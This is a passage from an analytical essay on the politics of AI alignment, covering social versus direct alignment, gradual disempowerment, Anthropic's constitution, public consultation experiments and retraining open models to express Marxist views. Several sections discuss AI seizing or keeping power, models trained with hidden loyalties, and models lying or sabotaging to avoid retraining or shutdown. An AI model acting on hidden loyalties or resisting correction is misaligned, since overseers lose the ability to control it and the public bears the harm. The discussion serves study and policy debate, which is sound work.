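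A tax of 15 on the action would leave the company with a net loss of 5, so it would stop giving the instruction and no one would have to retrain the agent. The victims could also offer the company 12 to stop, but if there are 1,500 of them and each loses a hundredth of a unit, none of them will bother. Korinek and Balwit therefore look mainly to government to act through bans, minimum standards, taxes and rights to sue. They also want some norms to apply to AI systems themselves, such as a requirement that a lending model be unbiased, which would limit what an unscrupulous operator could do with them.

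Developers can't build an agent that refuses the harmful instruction until somebody specifies what society wants. The instruction gives the operator 10 and takes 15 from a neighbour, so it lowers social welfare by 5 if welfare is the sum of everyone's gains and losses. It may still pass under a rule named after the philosopher John Rawls, which considers only the worst-off person. If the operator starts with 5 and the neighbour with 100, they end up with 15 and 85, and the worst-off person is better off. Voting can't always decide the matter either, because majorities may prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Korinek and Balwit settle for a partial ranking, which covers only the choices on which nearly everyone agrees. They count a system as socially aligned if it doesn't contradict that ranking.

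Social alignment may not restrain companies as some people hope. Most societies let a firm take customers from its rivals by lawful competition, and Korinek and Balwit accept that a company's AI can be aligned with society while imposing large costs on competitors. By their definition, a socially aligned agent could help its owner gradually dominate a whole market by lawful means.

Outsiders can also lose when the operator means no harm. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, give the example of a scheduling assistant that keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms for a manager until her colleagues struggle to find one. They measure a person's influence as the mutual information between her actions and the future state of her surroundings:

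$$E = I(\text{actions};\ \text{future state})$$

If a bystander has four equally likely moves and each leads somewhere different, her influence is 2 bits. If an assistant pushes boxes around until the four moves lead to only two places, two moves to each, her influence falls to 1 bit. It falls to zero if she ends up in the same place whatever she does.

Yang and colleagues trained assistants to maximize a user's influence in simulated grids with walls and movable boxes. They compared the bystander's influence with what it would have been under a reference assistant, such as one that acted at random. Depending on the set-up, the bystander lost influence in 27 to 96 percent of the grids. The rate varied a lot with the assistant's objective, and more capable assistants did not always do more damage, so designers have some room to avoid the problem. The percentages count any loss, however small,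 and the simulated bystanders never adapt or complain, whereas the manager's colleagues would.

None of this is specific to companies. Critics who say that alignment strengthens companies in particular need to show how. Their three main arguments are that obedient systems replace people who could refuse orders, that a reputation for safety attracts customers, and that safety rules keep out smaller competitors.

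### Staff who can refuse

Organizations have always needed people to get things done. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that this dependence protects the public more than most people realize. Police and soldiers can refuse an order, or stand aside while others overthrow the government. Officials use discretion when they apply the law, and workers can strike. If a government replaced these people with AI that it could control, as alignment research is supposed to make possible, the AI would not build its own power base, take bribes or defy the government out of conviction.

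Korinek and Balwit point out that a corporation responds to social pressure only through the people who work there. Employees who think a product is unethical can argue with their managers, warn the public or resign. If directly aligned agents replace those employees, the company saves their wages but also loses the people who might have objected.

It's harder to show that this has begun. In *Extinction-level capitalism* (2026), Matthew Butterick describes a technology company that laid off 40 percent of its staff in early 2026, credited AI, and saw its share price rise by nearly 25 percent. Butterick, a lawyer and programmer who represents plaintiffs in several lawsuits against AI companies, says it makes no difference to his argument whether such layoffs reflect what AI can already do or only what managers expect of it. But it matters a great deal to the argument about refusal, because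 a company that fires people to please investors doesn't necessarily have AI agents that can replace them. A better sign would be a lasting fall in the share of national income that goes to workers. According to Kulveit and colleagues, that share has stayed at around 60 percent in the United States for over a century.

People may lose the power to refuse before they lose their jobs. Sharma and colleagues studied Claude conversations and found users handing over their judgment. They expect workers to compete with teams of people and AI assistants before they compete with AI alone. If those teams win because they are faster, but their members defer to the assistant, important work could drift away from human values even though a person still approves it. Sharma and colleagues offer this as a conjecture, and their data come from individual conversations, which can't show whether it happens in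 workplaces.

Whether an AI system can replace a worker depends at least as much on its capability as on its obedience. Nobody would replace a tax inspector with a perfectly loyal system that couldn't read a balance sheet. But in jobs where betrayal would be disastrous, such as guarding a president or running a weapons system, an employer would hesitate to use even a highly capable system without some assurance that it was aligned. Alignment research therefore probably contributes most to replacing people in these jobs, where a worker's refusal to obey matters most.

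### A reputation for safety

OpenAI advertised GPT-6 Astra's alignment, and similar claims seem to have helped Anthropic win the European Parliament's archive contract. Public contracts like this can give a company influence as well as money. Butterick quotes the head of an AI company who hopes AI will help provide health services, social security and tax administration. Once a government has built those services around one supplier's model, it can't easily punish that supplier.

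The Parliament's contract is only one case, though, and OpenAI's recent history suggests that a company can succeed commercially without a good safety record. The AI Now Institute, a research group that campaigns against the concentration of power in technology companies, put OpenAI's valuation at $300 billion in its report *Artificial Power* (2025). In November 2026, after the Hugging Face attack and the pause in training, OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, more than four times as high. Investors seem to have cared more about what the models could do than about the company's safety record. OpenAI might have been worth even more with a clean record, but its reputation evidently did not stop its growth.

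Reputation may matter more to customers who can't judge the models themselves. A parliamentary archivist, for example, has no practical way to test whether a model's values are sound, so she relies on the company's account of them. If that account is wrong, a competitor with a safer model and a smaller marketing budget may lose the contract. Independent testing would remedy this and would also help honest companies prove their claims.

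### Rules that large companies can afford

Economists call it regulatory capture when an industry shapes the rules meant to restrain it. Safety rules are vulnerable to this because much of the cost of complying is fixed. Suppose an annual audit, with the staff to prepare for it, costs $5 million. That would be 0.01 percent of revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion a year, but a quarter of revenue for a start-up that takes in $20 million. Large developers also employ most of the people who know how to test advanced models, so legislators are likely to write those developers' existing practices into law.

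The industry's lobbying gives this theory mixed support. Reuters's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* reports that OpenAI called for binding national regulation in September 2026, as the theory would predict of a market leader. But AI Now says the industry has helped push governments around the world towards deregulation by presenting regulation as the enemy of innovation. The two positions are compatible, because a mild national law might replace stricter state laws. Still, if safety rules mainly protected large companies from competition, those companies would have little reason to fight them.

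The rules are too recent to provide much evidence of their effects. New York's RAISE Act, a law on frontier models, takes effect on 1 January 2027, and developers must register from November 2026, according to WXXI News's *NYS commission examining AI impacts on workforce* (2026). Any firm that can afford to train a frontier model can also afford to register it. The cost of computing already keeps small firms out of that market, and the law adds little to that barrier. Regulatory capture is a greater danger where rules apply to the many small businesses that adapt or deploy existing models.

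In September 2026 the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed an accord at the White House on internal controls, external auditors and board committees. The Associated Press reported it in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, so it can't shut out start-ups. But it could help the signatories by persuading legislators that companies that have agreed to police themselves don't need to be regulated by law. That would also serve the industry at the public's expense, but through too little regulation rather than too much.

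### Alignment in an economy organized around growth

Critics from political economy think these routes are symptoms of a larger economic problem. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* argues that an economy devoted to endless growth is misaligned with human wellbeing, so we should not expect AI systems developed within it to be better aligned. The companies that build them compete for profits, data and market dominance, and these incentives conflict with safety. The paper proposes "satisficing", or meeting several needs and limits at once without pushing any single goal to the extreme. It also recommends caps on data centres' energy use, collectively owned non-profit laboratories, and perhaps an international research institution modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory.

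Part of this follows from the example of the company that gains 10 by making others lose 15. Companies that need growth will mostly ask for things that bring it, and directly aligned systems will supply them. But the paper also claims that developers would be training a future AGI to pursue exponential growth as its own goal, possibly at humanity's expense. It doesn't explain how a company's need for growth would become a model's goal. People who rate a chatbot's answers, for example, aren't asked to favour the one that raises GDP. Competition doesn't depend on growth alone either, since a government that feared a rival's weapons would want powerful AI even if its economy had stopped growing.

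Butterick makes a similar case with less economics, relying on Winner's idea that some technologies suit a particular political order. He repeats Winner's example of the mechanical tomato harvester, which worked very well but which only wealthy growers could afford. The number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, and some 32,000 jobs disappeared. Butterick thinks AI could damage democracy in the same way, by concentrating capital as intended, even if it never malfunctions and no one uses it maliciously.

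Butterick assumes, for the sake of argument, that AI companies will make everyone materially better off, and asks what would happen if they handed out the benefits themselves. A private company could cut off someone's benefits because she criticized it, which the government in the United States can't do with unemployment payments. Workers in earlier industrial disputes had leverage because their employers needed them, but people who depended on an AI company for food or healthcare without working for it would have very little. This is speculative, as Butterick has to guess that companies would take over welfare and that governments would let them. He rules out heavy taxes on AI companies mainly because he thinks the companies would never consent, but governments don't normally need a taxpayer's consent.

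AI Now argues that a few firms hold power because they control most of each resource that advanced AI needs, including enormous amounts of computing power and data, scarce specialists, and ways to reach paying customers. On its account, these firms saw around 2012 that larger models trained on more data performed better, and moved quickly to extend the advantages they already had. By 2025 the main players were Microsoft, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI, along with OpenAI and Anthropic, which were backed by large technology companies. AI Now therefore asks whether OpenAI's unaccountable power is good for society, and considers it a distraction to ask whether ChatGPT is useful.

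On this account, alignment matters less than many critics suppose. AI Now says that its argument holds even if the technology doesn't work well, and that companies and governments impose faulty systems on people who can't opt out. If an AI system strengthens its owner even when it fails, the owner's power can't come mainly from alignment. Alignment may still add to that power, because scarce computing power is worth more when the product running on it does what customers ask, but stopping all alignment research wouldn't change who owns the data centres.

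### Gradual disempowerment

Some alignment researchers accept much of this criticism and extend it. Jan Kulveit, whose group in Prague studies the alignment of complex systems, writes with his co-authors that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions is not enough to keep people in control of their societies. They also apply the term "alignment" to institutions, so that an economy or a state is aligned to the extent that it gives people what they want.

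"Gradual Disempowerment" (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that institutions have remained fairly well aligned partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting or by choosing what to buy. More importantly, institutions need human labour and thought to function, so they have to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and cooperative. The paper predicts that as AI replaces that labour, firms that insist on human oversight will lose to firms that don't, and people will earn less from wages, leaving them less money with which to influence the economy. The companies that gain can spend their profits on lobbying and on shaping public opinion, which makes it harder for voters to reverse this shift.

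Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In "relative disempowerment", people may be richer than ever, through share ownership or a basic income, but have less and less say in decisions. In "absolute disempowerment", people can't get necessities, because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. Either could happen without any system deceiving its makers or trying to seize power.

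Kulveit and colleagues cite countries that live on oil revenue as evidence about how states behave. Because these governments don't depend on taxing their citizens, they can ignore them. A government funded by taxes on AI profits might do the same. The change could be large in the United States, where, according to Butterick, income taxes provided 48 percent of federal revenue in 2023 and payroll taxes another 36 percent. Some income tax falls on investments rather than wages, so the government depends on workers for somewhat less than the combined 84 percent. The oil pattern also has exceptions, such as Norway, which was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. This suggests that strong institutions can survive if they exist before the money arrives.

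This scenario differs from the usual criticism of corporate power in that the companies' owners eventually lose influence too. Managers hand more and more decisions to AI systems because their competitors do, until nobody at the company can follow what the company is doing. Corporate power would then be a stage on the way to a world in which no human has much influence.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, observes that these scenarios all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. People would keep their leverage if progress stalled while they were still better than machines at many important jobs. Kulveit and colleagues describe mechanisms and incentives but don't estimate how fast such a scenario would unfold. They also admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop it, which makes it hard to say what alignment researchers should do differently.

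### Using aligned AI to seize power

Other researchers study a faster danger, that a head of state, a general or the head of an AI company could use AI to take power illegally. Such a person has always needed thousands of others to carry out orders, but loyal AI systems could do the work of soldiers, officials and analysts. A developer might also train models with a hidden loyalty to one person, sell them to a government, and rely on that loyalty later.

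Intent alignment would not protect against such a plot, since the AI would be trying to do what the plotter wanted. Alignment research could still help prevent it, because methods for finding hidden aims in a model may also reveal aims that somebody put there on purpose. The plot would also make an AI takeover easier. Its leader would have to trust his AI systems with weapons and would have few people left to watch them, so a system with its own aims could more easily keep the power for itself.

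Developers can also train models to refuse. In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic tells the model not to help anyone, explicitly including Anthropic, concentrate power illegitimately. The company compares Claude to a soldier who refuses to fire on peaceful protesters, and asks it to think of itself as one of the many hands that people have always needed to seize power. This directly addresses the worry about staff who can't refuse. In Korinek and Balwit's terms, Anthropic has given up some direct alignment for social alignment.

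The rule works best for flagrant cases. A model that refuses to plan a coup will probably still draft a merger agreement, a bid for a defence contract and a lobbying campaign, which are all lawful and may all add to a company's power. If the model refused these too, it would be enforcing its developer's opinions about competition policy. The constitution also applies only to Anthropic's general-access models, and the company trains some specialized models that do not fully fit it.

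Alignment researchers also reply that unaligned systems wouldn't spread power either. If an AI system pursued its own goals, the power a company lost would go to the system, not to the public. This argument is persuasive for systems capable of taking control, but less so for the agents of the next few years, where the likely result of poor alignment is an unreliable product. Businesses would then adopt AI more slowly and keep more employees, and legislators would have more time to act. Critics who want that delay have to accept the accidents that come with unreliable agents and hope that companies wouldn't deploy such agents anyway. The attack on Hugging Face suggests that the accidents could be serious.

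### Whether a company can bind itself

Anthropic wrote Claude's rule against helping Anthropic seize power, and it could train a new model without that rule. The rule therefore differs from the conscience of a soldier who refuses an order, which the army didn't write and can't edit. It would be some obstacle to a rogue employee or a customer. Against the company's own leadership, it holds only as long as the leadership wants to keep it or enough of the staff who train the models would object to removing it. Staff objections become a weaker protection if AI systems take over the training work.

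Publishing a rule makes it a little more credible, because outsiders can notice when it changes and complain. They noticed when Anthropic withdrew its pledge to pause development, but the company went ahead anyway. An unusual ownership structure may not last either. OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit with a mission to benefit humanity, but later created a for-profit business to raise the money it needed for computing. Converting the laboratories to non-profits may therefore not be enough.

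A promise is more credible when breaking it is expensive. Suppose a company that cares only about money would gain 10 by breaking a promise, but would lose 15 in fines and business if anyone found out. It will keep the promise only if the chance of discovery is above two-thirds. An external auditor with full access could raise that chance considerably, so the White House accord may do some good even without legal force. But signatories can choose to leave it, and if a company stood to gain control of the most powerful technology in the world, the threat of losing business would do little to deter it.

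Only someone with power over the company can raise the penalty enough. A legislature could require every developer to train its models to refuse certain tasks, and could send inspectors to check. Korinek and Balwit want society to impose norms like this directly on AI systems. The requirement would bind the company, but the government might exempt its own military and police models. A court or an opposition party would then need the right to inspect those models too, and technical staff who could tell whether the models still refused the tasks.

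## Who decides what counts as aligned

If a law required developers to train their models to refuse certain tasks, someone would have to choose those tasks. Developers currently make that choice themselves. Critics say that the word "alignment" hides how much power this gives them. Who may set rules for everyone else is a political question, but describing it as the problem of aligning a machine with human values makes it look like an engineering question that engineers should answer.

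### The belief in runaway technology

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. The signatories warned of an "out-of-control race" to build digital minds that nobody could reliably control. A policy brief that went with the letter asked for much more public money for alignment research. Critics who draw on Marx and on Langdon Winner find three misconceptions in this picture:

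- AI has a will of its own. People have long attributed life to machines they don't understand. Marx wrote of the "demonic power" of the nineteenth-century factory, and in the 1980s people spoke of home computers as if they had volition. It is easier to suppose that a chatbot has a personality than to study how it works.
- The development of AI has escaped human control.
- Better algorithms, guided by better ethical principles, would restore that control.

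Winner had examined the second belief in *Autonomous Technology* (1977). He accepted that technology always does more than we intend, and that changes can come so fast that people feel swept along. But he thought it absurd to conclude that nobody was choosing any more, because there are always industrialists behind industrialization. On this view, most people never had control of AI, so humanity has not lost it. A small number of governments, companies and rulers deliberately steer it and set its pace, much as Henry Ford sped up his assembly line. The critics conclude that the alignment problem is political and that no algorithm will solve it.

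OpenAI's conduct in 2026 partly supports Winner. Its pause in training is hard to reconcile with the idea that nobody can stop the technology, but the incidents that led to the pause show that OpenAI did not fully control what its models did. A system can behave this way without will or consciousness if it has a badly specified goal and enough skill to pursue it, so the charge of animism does not eliminate the technical problem.

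Humans can make each decision and still not control the outcome. Suppose each of three laboratories would slow down if the other two did, but not otherwise. All three may carry on at full speed although none of them wants to. They lack an agreement or a law, so the critics are right in this case that humans don't have control, but wrong about the reason.

Casper, who works in the field, makes a similar complaint in *Reframing AI Safety as a Neverending Institutional Challenge*. He finds it convenient that the alignment goals AI companies say will prevent catastrophe could also bring them trillions of dollars and enough power to rival democratic institutions. A commenter on the paper objected that the researchers he could think of constantly discuss governance and competitive races. He also argued that technical alignment remains necessary, because without it more and more people would get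 hold of powerful systems that are indifferent to whether humans live or die. Both can be right, since making systems controllable may be necessary but doesn't settle who should control them.

### Thick alignment

Alondra Nelson, a sociologist at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton and a former acting director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, calls the usual technical approach "thin alignment". She takes the contrast between thin and thick from the anthropologist Clifford Geertz, who took it from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. Ryle imagined two boys who each quickly close one eye, one because of a twitch and the other to wink at a friend. A thin description is the same for both boys because it records only the movement, while a thick description includes what the movement means to the people involved.

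In a lecture at Oxford in October 2023, Nelson applied this to AI. According to the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Overview of the Ethics in AI Annual Lecture with Alondra Nelson*, she defined thick alignment as sociotechnical analysis that describes AI systems in context, including how people use them, who has which incentives and who holds power. She said this work would "both reflect and constitute human values". "Constitute" is the more ambitious claim, because if people partly work out what they value by deciding what to do with a technology, an engineer can't look up those values first and then encode them.

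*Thick Alignment and the Future of AI Governance* (Nelson and Green, 2026) discusses chatbots to which young people became deeply attached. Some of these young people later harmed or killed themselves. Nelson thinks the chatbots had probably passed some minimal testing and alignment, because they responded fairly reliably to a given range of inputs. In her view, their makers had not asked seriously enough what would happen when people did something very human and turned to the chatbots for therapy and companionship.

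Nelson's model for asking such questions early is the programme on ethical, legal and social implications that began with the Human Genome Project. The programme did not prevent a researcher in China from editing the genes of human embryos. But after years of debate about such a case, scientists around the world condemned him almost at once, while people still argue over whether a chatbot can be to blame for a suicide. Such quick agreement is a modest benefit, as Nelson more or less admits, and the researcher's prison sentence came from a Chinese court, not the ethicists.

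Nelson and Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, raise the political question in the title of their 2023 *Science* editorial, "AI safety on whose terms?" In *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science*, Lazar describes the editorial as an argument against a narrow technical approach and for placing an AI system's risks within the broader social systems it belongs to. This argument addresses what safety researchers should study, but not who should make the final decision once their work is done.

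Nelson's work in government shows more clearly what she wants. Her team at the White House spent about a year consulting the public before it published the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* in 2022. It printed an e-mail address in *Wired* and received fewer messages than it expected. Everyone on the team kept two hours free each Tuesday to talk to anyone who asked, including rabbis and high school students. The resulting principles were simple, such as that people should know when an AI system has been part of a decision about their mortgage or job, and should have some recourse if they disagree with the result.

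The blueprint had no legal force, however, so companies could ignore it. Nelson says that schools still teach it and that it changed what people expect, even though the administration that wrote it has left office. She doubts that the United States will pass binding rules, and relies partly on companies' concern for their brands. She argues that companies need people to adopt their products, and that too few will while half the public or more distrusts AI. OpenAI's rising valuation suggests that investors, at least, are not very worried about this. As Nelson herself mentions, consumers also have little leverage over AI built into services they can't avoid.

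### Aligned enough, for whom, and at what cost

LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, tries to build the political question into the definition of alignment. He starts from a standard problem in economics. A principal, such as a homeowner, delegates work to an agent, such as a builder, who may want something different or know things that the homeowner doesn't. LaCroix puts an AI system in the builder's place and describes three ways in which the arrangement can fail:

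- The system's formal objective may be a poor substitute for what the principal wants.
- The principal may be unable to see or check what the system does.
- There may be several principals who want different things.

He calls these the axes of objectives, information and principals. Progress on one can leave the others unchanged or make them worse. For example, consulting more people may make it harder to state any objective.

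Predictive policing shows how the three interact. A police force wants less crime, but nobody can observe future crime, so developers train the system on records of past arrests, which reflect where police went more than where crime happened. The system sends officers back to the same districts, they make more arrests there, and the new arrests seem to confirm the prediction. The residents bear the consequences and have the least opportunity to correct the data. A more accurate predictor of arrests would serve the people who ordered the system and could treat these residents worse.

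If LaCroix is right, "Is this model aligned?" is an incomplete question, like asking whether a town is far away without saying from where. He would ask whether the model is aligned enough, for whom, and what is given up to align it. He also proposes a "scaling hypothesis", that alignment gets harder as systems become more general, are used in more settings and affect more kinds of people. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, had a precise target and few people with conflicting demands on it, while a chatbot for everyone lacks a precise target and faces many conflicting demands. The hypothesis is plausible, but LaCroix supports it with examples rather than measurements.

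He divides principals into "shareholders", who create, deploy or profit from a system, and "stakeholders", whom it affects. But his shareholders include regulators and ordinary users as well as companies, so the term obscures who controls the system. Someone who pays $20 a month for a chatbot has no more say over its training than someone who has never used it, whereas the company can change its behaviour for both of them.

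Alignment researchers have a mathematical argument of their own for including more people in deciding what counts as aligned. Valenzuela and Harding (2024) report in *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* that Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT presented a result he had proved with Simon Zhuang. If a system optimizes only some of the things a person cares about, then under mild assumptions it eventually makes that person arbitrarily badly off, because it gains on what it measures by sacrificing what it doesn't. Hadfield-Menell pointed out that the same proof applies if the neglected concerns belong to other people.

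A council might ask an AI system to divide 100 hours of staff time between English-speaking and Welsh-speaking callers, and score it only on how long the English speakers wait. Each hour moved from the Welsh speakers would improve the score, so the system would keep moving hours until they had none, leaving them worse off than before the council installed it. Members of the workshop's audience observed that the argument is weaker where people's interests are linked. If most Welsh-speaking callers had relatives in the English queue, for example, neglecting them would eventually affect the score. The argument still gives people who care only about the technical problem a reason to ask whose concerns the objective leaves out.

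### Retraining a model's politics

Whoever controls the last stages of training can also shift the political opinions a model expresses. Kronlund-Drouault (*Propaganda is All You Need*, 2024) tried this with Marxist texts, chosen because many good ones are free. He trained a model based on Meta's Llama using ORPO, a method that trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. He also got Google's Gemma to express Marxist views, and trained the older GPT-2 on plain Trotskyist text.

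He measured political leaning in two ways. In the first, a large language model questioned the retrained one to draw out its politics, and a panel of GPT-4, Claude and a Mistral model then rated the conversation. In the second, he took between 10 and 100 prompts about real events, generated typical liberal, conservative and Marxist answers to each, and measured how far the model's answers were from these. He plots the results on charts that resemble a political compass, but his text doesn't give a figure for how far either model moved. The only figures are for GPT-2, and they measure political leaning less directly, through the distances between words. A language model represents each word as a list of numbers, and the distance between two lists roughly indicates how differently the model treats the words.

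| Pair of words in GPT-2 | Distance before training | Distance after training |
|---|---|---|
| Stalin and Marx | 1,984 | 2,249 |
| Communism and authoritarianism | 1,523 | 5,345 |
| Fascism and capitalism | 2,199 | 385 |

These changes fit the views of a Trotskyist, who thinks that Stalin betrayed Marx and that capitalism breeds fascism. But Kronlund-Drouault describes the pairs as cherry-picked. Further training on almost any text would change some distances, and he describes no comparison with a model trained on the same amount of unpolitical writing. He also acknowledges that if the panel of GPT-4, Claude and Mistral shares a leaning, it will rate a model with that leaning as neutral.

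The experiment is therefore weak evidence about the size of the effect, though it would be surprising if there were none. It gives even less support to his larger thesis that for-profit companies align their models with the outlook of the ruling class. He showed that a person who wants a Marxist model can make some progress towards one, but he did not examine OpenAI's or Anthropic's data and instructions to see whether either company does anything comparable for capitalism. His clearest example of an owner with political aims is Elon Musk, whose company built Grok as an alternative to chatbots that Musk considered too "woke".

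Contrary to the usual account of corporate control, outsiders can also change how some models are aligned. Kronlund-Drouault could do this on his own because Meta and Google had published their models' weights. Anyone with modest equipment, including a propagandist, can retrain such a model. Only the company can retrain a closed model, and the people who use it, perhaps to sort thousands of letters from the public, would have great difficulty noticing a slight slant.

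### Fair principles for people who disagree

Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, accepts much of this criticism. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), he argues that because people will go on disagreeing about morality, we should look for principles they could all regard as a fair basis for living with the same technology, rather than try to discover the true morality and install it. He considers three ways to find such principles. People with different worldviews may already agree on some, such as basic human rights. They could ask what rules they would choose if they didn't know their own wealth, sex or religion, a thought experiment that comes from John Rawls. Or they could vote and combine the results.

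Choosing an AI system's rules through a fair process answers critics who say that alignment researchers assume a single set of human values. It also separates whether a rule was chosen fairly from what the rule says. A religious conservative and a secular liberal might both accept how a chatbot discusses abortion if they trusted the process used to choose its instructions, even if each would have written them differently.

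LaCroix replies that agreement on a procedure deals with only one of his three axes. The principles still have to be turned into a training objective, which may be a poor substitute for them, and the public still can't see inside the model to check. He also doubts that any real procedure would be entirely fair, since people bring unequal expertise and power to it. These objections don't refute Gabriel, who was writing about how to choose principles, not how to enforce them. But the critics' question matters for enforcement, because imagined people who would have agreed to a rule can't complain when a company drops it. Real people have to be able to complain on their behalf.

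### What happened when companies asked the public

Several companies have consulted real people. *Structural transparency of societal AI alignment through Institutional Logics* (Sarkar and Faik, 2026) offers a way to tell whether such consultation is meaningful. An "institutional logic" is a shared set of assumptions about what counts as rational and legitimate. Markets reward profit, professions value expertise, and democratic states base their claim to legitimacy on participation. When a company adopts the language of participation, Sarkar and Faik ask whether it has formed a "hybrid" logic, in which participation shapes its decisions, or has "hijacked" the language to serve its existing aims.

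Sarkar and Faik look for three signs of a hybrid: participation lasts, it affects core practices such as evaluation and accountability, and the company has a credible way to settle conflicts between participation and profit. They exclude decisions where consultation would be illegal or pointless, such as choosing a numerical setting for a training run. The test is sensible because it doesn't require anyone to guess at motives, although they illustrate their framework only with a hypothetical university tutoring system.

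Gabriel and his colleague Nahema Marchal presented one such consultation, called STELA, at the same workshop as Hadfield-Menell. Google DeepMind's researchers brought together focus groups of women, African Americans, Latinos and Southeast Asian Americans to discuss what a model had written, instead of paying crowdworkers to rate answers individually. The researchers condensed the discussions into rules, which experts then reviewed. The rules differed in important ways from those developers had written, and participants said the process made them feel empowered. Valenzuela and Harding record that the audience had doubts because a leading AI developer had run the study, its researchers had written the final rules, and nobody had explained why these groups should take part but not, for example, the white working class. Marchal and Gabriel also acknowledged the concern about whether private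 companies should lead such processes at all.

Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI experiment went further because it trained a model on rules chosen by the public. Working with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, the company recruited a representative sample of about 1,000 Americans, who voted on proposed rules for a chatbot and could add their own for others to vote on. The organizers turned the rules with enough agreement across the sample into a "public" constitution, which differed significantly from the one Anthropic's staff had written. The company then trained one model on each constitution.

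The two models performed equally well, but the one with the public constitution showed slightly less social bias on BBQ, the stereotype benchmark described earlier. This shows that a company can use rules from the public without damaging its product, which removes one excuse for not doing so. It doesn't show that the public's rules were better in general, and a sample of Americans can't represent users elsewhere.

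Keeping only the rules that most people accept may also shut out minorities, as participants in the workshop pointed out. There is a less obvious problem with the whole document. Suppose that 90 percent of people accept each of 20 rules, and that their opinions on one rule tell us nothing about their opinions on another. The share who accept all 20 is

$$0.9^{20} \approx 0.12$$

or about one person in eight. Real opinions go together more than this, so the true share would be higher. But a constitution made entirely of popular rules need not be popular as a constitution, and Anthropic didn't ask participants to ratify the final text.

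The vote did not bind the company either. When Anthropic released Claude 3 in 2024, it said it had added one principle from the project, on respect for disability rights, to Claude's constitution. Anthropic had chosen what to adopt from the proposals of a thousand people. By Sarkar and Faik's test, the public's rules had reached the core of the training process, but only in an experiment, and if participants and the company disagreed, the company's view prevailed.

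OpenAI's experiment was even less binding. In 2023 it gave ten teams $100,000 each to design ways for the public to help decide how AI should behave. It said at the outset that it didn't intend the results to bind its decisions, at least for the time being. The grants may have produced useful methods, but OpenAI would have had no obligation to stop a profitable practice if a team found that the public wanted it to stop.

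### Anthropic's constitution for Claude

In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude. Earlier versions were mainly lists of principles, while this one is a long essay that explains the company's reasons, in the hope that Claude will understand them and apply them to new cases. Its main author is Amanda Askell, a philosopher at Anthropic, and the other leading contributors were also Anthropic employees. The company asked several Claude models to comment on the text.

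Anthropic uses the document in training and says it has final authority over the company's other guidelines for Claude. It passes two of Sarkar and Faik's tests quite well, since the company has used written principles for years and they affect its main product. Anthropic presents its freedom to rewrite the text as humility, and expects parts of the current version to look mistaken later. That freedom is reasonable for a document about a technology that changes so quickly, but it also means that no outsider has to approve an amendment.

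Anthropic says that its official decision-making processes prevail if the people Claude serves disagree about how to oversee it. Claude may refuse to take part in something it considers wrong, even if Anthropic asks, but it should not lie or sabotage its work to stop the company from correcting, retraining or shutting it down. Anthropic reasons that current laws and norms make it responsible for Claude, and that a model that chose a different overseer for itself would be dangerous. It does not claim that its wisdom entitles it to this position.

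This argument is a good reason not to let Claude decide, but it only weakly supports letting Anthropic decide alone, because the laws it relies on barely cover what values a company may give a chatbot. Anthropic is responsible for Claude much as a newspaper's owner is responsible for its editorials, though Claude, unlike nearly all newspapers, has private conversations with millions of people.

A national constitution, by contrast, binds the people who govern under it. The Stanford McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society, which helped host the workshop, asked what could keep people engaged with a model's rules the way litigation and civil disobedience keep citizens engaged with their country's. Nobody has built anything like this for Claude. A user who thinks Claude has broken its constitution can complain to Anthropic or post the conversation online, but can't take the matter to a constitutional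 court. Anthropic might answer that it never meant "constitution" in the legal sense, and was thinking of what constitutes Claude's character. In that case, the document shouldn't gain any legitimacy from the legal sense.

Companies can make a serious case that the alternatives could be worse. Somebody has to choose a model's instructions before the public has finished deliberating. A government with the power to overrule Anthropic could also use that power to dictate a model's politics, and Kronlund-Drouault's experiment suggests that this would not be technically hard. Critics who want public control therefore need to say which public body would have it, what that body could change, and who could stop it.

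In late 2022, for example, San Francisco's elected supervisors voted to let the police use robots to kill people in extreme emergencies. Residents protested, and about a week later the supervisors reversed their decision. The protesters knew no more about robotics than the participants in Anthropic's experiment knew about language models. They succeeded because the police needed approval for the policy from supervisors who depended on residents' votes.

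## The beliefs and funding behind the alignment community

Anthropic's staff can rewrite Claude's constitution without anyone else's approval, so it matters what they believe and where they learned it. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), and Émile Torres, a philosopher, argue that a family of movements with roots in eugenics inspired both the attempt to build AGI and much of the fear of it. Torres belonged to one of these movements for years. Other researchers have studied how people enter alignment research, what they read and who pays them. Their work doesn't depend on the claim about eugenics.

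### The TESCREAL argument

Torres and Gebru coined the acronym TESCREAL to save space. In Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Torres recalls that when they wrote about influential people in AI, they kept having to list the movements each person belonged to. The list was longest for the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had ties to all seven.

| Movement | Central idea |
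|---|---|
| Transhumanism | People should use technology to enhance their minds and bodies radically |
| Extropianism | An early organized form of transhumanism, from around 1990 |
| Singularitarianism | AI will at some point improve itself until it far exceeds human intelligence |
| Cosmism (modern) | Our descendants should spread through space and re-engineer the universe |
| Rationalism | People can train themselves to reason and decide better |
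| Effective altruism (EA) | People should use evidence and reason to do the most good they can |
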